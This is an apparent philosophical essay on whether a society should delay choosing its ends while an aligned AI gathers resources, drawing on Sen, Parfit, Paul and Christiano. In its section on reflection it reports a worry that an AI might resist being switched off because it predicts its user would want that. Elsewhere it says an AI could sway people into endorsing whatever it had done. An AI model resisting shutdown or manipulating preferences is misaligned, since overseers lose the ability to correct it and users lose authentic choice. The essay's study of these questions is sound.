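### Choosing before the judging is finished

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen pointed out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. One of his examples was Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Sen considered the case in which the ass has not managed to rank the haystacks, rather than the case in which it thinks them equally good and either would do. Its mistake is to wait for a ranking, since it knows that either haystack is better than starving.

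Sen used the case to separate two standards for a choice:

- An option *x* is *best* on a menu *S* if $x R y$ for every *y* in *S*, where *R* means "is at least as good as".
- An option *x* is *maximal* on *S* if no *y* in *S* satisfies $y P x$, where *P* means "is better than".

The ass has no best option, because it can't judge either haystack to be at least as good as the other. Both haystacks are maximal, because it judges neither to be worse than any other option. Sen thought a maximal choice is all we can reasonably ask of someone whose ranking is incomplete.

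Some gaps in a ranking close with more thought or information. Sen called these tentative, and used "assertive incompleteness" for cases where a person thinks the matter through and concludes that two options can't be ranked. A long accumulation period helps only with tentative gaps. If settling the planets and preserving them couldn't be ranked, a society that studied the question for two centuries would still have to pick one without a ranking.

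A coalition that is gathering resources still has to act before it chooses its ends. Suppose it needs a partner to build its power stations. A secretive firm offers fast growth, which the coalition scores at 9, but little public oversight, which it scores at 3. An open consortium scores 5 for growth and 8 for oversight. Doing nothing scores 2 on both. The coalition can't rank the two partners until it decides how much public oversight matters, and it has postponed that decision. Either partner is better than doing nothing, so it picks one and signs with the firm. By Sen's weaker standard, that choice is acceptable.

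But the standard applies to only one set of options at a time. Thirty years later the coalition may switch to the consortium, whose terms have fallen to 4 and 7. It still can't rank the partners, so this choice is maximal too. But it now has a deal worse on both counts than the one it turned down at the start. It could avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it had already given up. Over two centuries, somebody would have to keep a record of those options, and people who had never met the original members would have to respect it.

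The coalition also can't judge which risks are worth taking without some idea of what its resources are for. Suppose a project would double those resources but has a 5% chance of destroying everything. If twice the resources would do twice the good, the project raises expected value from 1 to 1.9. If the coalition only wants a decent life for everyone on one planet, and already has enough resources for that, the project adds a 5% risk and no benefit.

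Christiano mentions both partners and risk, though for another purpose. He notes that people can gain influence by working with others who share their values, and that a majority can copy this from a minority. But someone who hasn't settled her values doesn't know whom to favour. Christiano also notes that agents who don't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents can't. He considers this a small problem, because anyone who wanted to cause extinction could do so more easily on purpose than by accident. In the comments he describes the aligned AI as gathering what its user thinks valuable "without costs that the user would consider serious". An AI can do this only if the user can already say which costs are serious.

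Wei Dai raised a related problem. An unaligned AI might use up things that humans would later turn out to need, in order to get things it needs. An aligned AI that copied it would do the same, and humans would find out too late. Dai withdrew the point because Christiano expected people to settle on their own judgements before reaching most of the universe's resources. That answer works for hydrogen, since distant galaxies hold plenty of it, but not for a language, a coastline or a neighbour's trust, which people could destroy in the plan's first century.

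None of this makes the plan incoherent. A coalition can choose partners and accept risks while leaving most large questions open. But those early choices may limit which ends it can choose later, as enrolling in medical school narrows a student's choice of career, and the coalition should recognise this when it makes them.

### The Russian nobleman and his wife

One of the four conditions under which deciding later loses nothing was that the present holders would accept whoever chooses. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, described a man who would not accept his own older self. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent.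 He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his later self.

He does lose them, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Most people think that someone who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, as long as the one doing the releasing is thinking clearly. If a smoker makes a friend promise not to give him cigarettes and then pleads for one, the friend can attribute the plea to addiction. The landowner, however, has simply changed his mind. So if his wife thinks he can't release her, she must think that he is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

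Parfit thought the wife's attitude was reasonable. On his view, being the same person over time involves nothing beyond bodily and psychological continuity, and psychological connections can weaken over the years. When they are weak enough, we may speak of successive selves, as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. He said that his view makes her attitude more plausible but does not prove it right.

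An AI that gathers resources for people and asks them later what to do would be in the same position as the Russian's wife. She can do what her husband now asks and revoke the document, or she can side with his younger self and refuse a sane adult the use of his own property. Under Christiano's plan, the AI would by default do what people ask at the time. The Russian avoided this by choosing his end before he had the land, so he never held flexible influence.

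If the accumulation period is long, most of the people who choose would have been born after it began. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that if a particular person had not been conceived within a month of when she was, she would never have existed. Spending a century gathering resources would change where people work and whom they meet, so almost everyone who makes the final choice would exist only because of the wait. They would have good reason to be glad of it whatever earlier people gave up, so their gratitude would be poor evidence that waiting was right.

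### Experiences that change the person who judges

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that the young can plan for the choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her to love her own child, and once she knows, she may rank her career, sleep and safety differently. Paul also imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire and whose friends have all done it and recommend it. Their testimony doesn't settle much, because they are judging by preferences they acquired when they became vampires.

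To use Kreps's formula for the value of an open menu, a person has to know how much she would value each option under every taste she might later have. If Paul is right, she can't know this for tastes she could acquire only through a new experience. The formula also assumes that she will discover her future taste. But if the waiting itself produces that taste, her choice of how to wait is already part of her choice of ends.

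Committing now doesn't avoid this difficulty. Nobody alive has lived for five hundred years or in a city on another planet, so a society that settled its ends today would be choosing things it couldn't yet appreciate. People who had tried such lives would know more about them, but would also have grown fond or sick of them. Those who hadn't tried them couldn't tell how much of the others' verdict came from what they had learned and how much from how their feelings had changed.

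### Drift and persuasion

Christiano thinks the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past is that people lost influence when values changed. He imagines a sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the distant future, who has no clear way to act on them because his descendants will want other things. But a nobleman who believes that later generations will be wiser and should get what they want only has to wait and keep his civilisation from doing anything rash.

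Christiano is mostly content with this. His own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, so he is inclined to "pay it forward". He could easily have been born later, and since he thinks he is more right than his ancestors, he should accept that his descendants may be more right than he is. He considers ordinary drift between generations perhaps ten times less worrying than other kinds of value change.

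This argument is at least partly process-based. The second nobleman wants each generation to have its turn, and he can be satisfied even if the world ends up in a state he would have hated. The argument won't persuade the Russian socialist, who doesn't believe that his older self is wiser. It also assumes that one generation follows another in the usual way. In 2019 Christiano thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, and that handing over to the next generation would then be optional. If so, people would have to decide early in the accumulation period whether to hand over, which is a large part of deciding who chooses humanity's ends.

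He is more worried about changes with no precedent. Genetic engineering might alter what people want, and culture and technology might together produce values as alien as any that engineering could. He also suspects that some values are easier to argue for than others, so people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtler one. If a computer searched through millions of arguments and found one that reliably converted people to this ideology, he wouldn't conclude that their conversion was fine.

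The plan is especially vulnerable to persuasion because the AI relies on a person to choose its ends. In Christiano's example, the AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, so a rival can redirect it by changing Paul's mind. An AI with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, can keep that goal even if it loses its factories. A rival could also threaten people's lives, for instance with an engineered plague, and an AI that depends on those people to choose its ends has to spend resources protecting them. As Lukas Finnveden noted in the comments, only some values need people to stay alive so that somebody knows what to spend the resources on.

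People could protect themselves from persuasion by talking to others only under strictly controlled conditions. Christiano doubts that many would accept this. It would also undermine the reason for waiting, because people usually improve their values by meeting others who disagree with them, reading things they didn't choose and living through events they didn't plan. Someone who spent a long time in isolation might keep their values intact but would learn very little about whether those values were good.

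### Preferences that form along the way

People's values can change without a rival's influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI that serves its users also helps to determine what they come to want. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment, but it draws on a large body of psychology. It cites one finding that is especially relevant to a society that has not chosen its ends. After people choose between two things, they tend to value the chosen one more, and this happens most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Thirty years later, the coalition that picked the secretive firm without being able to rank it might sincerely believe that public oversight never mattered much.

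In their model, a person's preferences, her beliefs and the state of the world all change at each step. Her next preferences depend on all three, and also on what the AI does now and how it presents information and options to her. So in this model, everything the AI does while it gathers resources helps produce people's later preferences, which the plan to ask them later treats as something the AI will read off at the end.

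Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on such influence. One is that people should still endorse the whole course of events when they judge it by the preferences they hold at the end. An AI could pass this test by persuading people to like whatever it had done, so the test does little without another of their limits, which caps the sum over time of the differences between people's expected preferences under the AI and under some baseline. Suppose preferences could be placed on a scale from 0 to 10, and the yearly differences could add up to at most 50. The AI could then keep people half a point from the baseline for a century, but only a quarter of a point for two centuries. The longer the wait, the less an AI may influence people at any one time, unless they agree to a looser cap.

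Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. Kanwal and Tran admit that the right comparison varies, and that in education, for example, it might be a human tutor. If the plan has machines run most of the economy for two hundred years, nobody knows what people would have wanted by the end without the machines.

They also recommend that an AI that is unsure what someone wants should preserve that person's options rather than commit her to its best guess. This is much like the advice to gather flexible influence. But they add that her ability to form and revise her preferences needs protection too. A society could leave a forest standing for two centuries and find that nobody wanted to walk in it any more, so the preserved option would make no difference to its choice.

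The wording of even a simple question can affect the answer. More people favour a medical treatment when doctors describe its results by how many patients survive rather than how many die, although the numbers are the same. An AI that faithfully waited and then asked people what they wanted would have to choose how to word the question, and that wording would be most likely to sway people with unsettled views.

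### Reflecting, and having the result predicted

Christiano usually uses "preference" to mean what a person would want after idealised reflection. In the comments under his post, Issa Rice pointed out that this could mean either that the person actually does the reflecting or that an AI predicts what she would conclude. Rice took Christiano's proposal to involve prediction, and was puzzled that an AI acting on the predicted conclusions would often displease the person it was serving, since people change their minds about many things when they reflect.

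Wei Dai raised the possibility that an AI might think its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and so resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano replied that people may want an AI to accept correction in every case, even where they would not have wanted this on reflection, because it makes the system more robust. He also conceded that someone might become selfish through reflecting and reject everything she now cares about, and that perhaps no process of reflection would capture what she really wants. He still thinks an idealised process of reflection is the best available, since anyone who found a better method could include it in the process.

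For someone with an outcome-based value, a correct prediction of where reflection would lead is as good as the reflection itself. Suppose a town would adopt a certain constitution after ten years of public argument, and an AI works out the text in an afternoon. The town ends up with the same laws whether it argues or takes the AI's text. A citizen who cares only about the laws is better off if the town takes the text, because she can live under them ten years sooner. Another citizen has a process-based value and wanted the townspeople to work out for themselves how to live together. If the town takes the AI's text, she loses nearly everything she wanted from the process, even though the prediction was correct, because nobody has argued, given way or come to understand why the neighbours wanted something else.

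The plan's reason for waiting is that people don't yet know what they want. If an AI could reliably predict their conclusions, this reason would no longer apply to people who care only about the final state, because they could ask it for the answer now. They might still want to gather resources before using them. Only people who want to do the thinking themselves would still need the long period of thought, and theirs is a process-based value.

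In practice, such predictions would be hard to trust. The only way to check one would be to go through the reflection it was meant to replace. Dai noted that an AI might start from a mistaken picture of the user's mind, in which case even flawless reasoning would lead to conclusions that aren't the user's. And if Paul is right that some experiences teach what nothing else can, the AI might have to simulate a person living through them, which comes close to making somebody else do the reflecting. As long as predictions remain unreliable, people with outcome-based values therefore also have reasons to prefer actual reflection.

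One compromise is for the AI to publish its predicted constitution along with the arguments for it, and for the townspeople to spend a year testing those arguments. Some would find this enough, as a mathematician may be satisfied with understanding a proof that a machine found. But people who already know the prediction may argue less freely, and they may settle on the predicted text because the AI predicted it.

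### Binding people who come later

Defenders of waiting have a strong reply. People who commit now also decide for others, and may decide badly. If Europe's noblemen had settled humanity's ends in 1550, they would probably have included religious persecution and the rule of lords over peasants. Later people also hold process-based values. A woman born in 2200 may want a part in choosing her society's purpose as much as anyone alive today, and she can't have one if her ancestors settled it for good.

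Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, applied a version of this objection to the nobleman's case. On Parfit's view, only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, so the middle-aged man can't release his wife from what she promised the young one. But the same view also implies that one self can't bind another. The young man therefore can't bind the middle-aged man, and by signing the document he gives away an inheritance that, on this view, belongs to someone else. He is entitled to give away only what he would inherit while still a socialist. His wife has also changed over the twenty years, so her promise may bind her less. Beck thought it unclear how these weakened claims balance out.

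The example also makes binding oneself look better than it is, because many readers sympathise with giving land to peasants. A young landowner might instead believe that God made some people serfs, fear that he will soften with age, and make his wife promise never to let him free them. Most of us would hope that she broke her word. Calling such a change corruption assumes that the younger self is right, and Parfit added that word between the two versions of his story. In 1973 the young man described the person he might become "only as his later self", and in the 1984 text that Beck quotes he describes him as "his corrupted later self".

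Later people have a claim, and distance in time doesn't weaken it. Parfit argues that someone who leaves broken glass in a wood harms a child who steps on it a hundred years later just as much as if the child were alive today. A bad constitution that nobody can amend also harms later people, and it harms more of them than the glass does.

But waiting doesn't leave later people free either. They inherit the partners their ancestors chose, the coastline their ancestors used up and tastes that formed while machines ran the economy. People born in 2200 have a claim to a part in the decision, which is a reason not to settle everything now. But that claim can't justify every generation leaving the whole decision to the next, because the people of 2200 would then have to give up their own part for those born in 2400, and nobody would ever take part, which is the problem of endless postponement again.

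The strength of the reply depends on what people commit and whether others can undo it. The Russian gave away one estate. His older self could still earn a living, publish attacks on socialism and try to buy the land back from the peasants. A town that writes its own constitution and includes a way to amend it takes little from later generations, who can rewrite it and so write something themselves. The reply is weak against commitments like these, but very strong against anyone who would fix the use of whole galaxies for good, since later people could neither reverse that decision nor find anything comparable left to decide.
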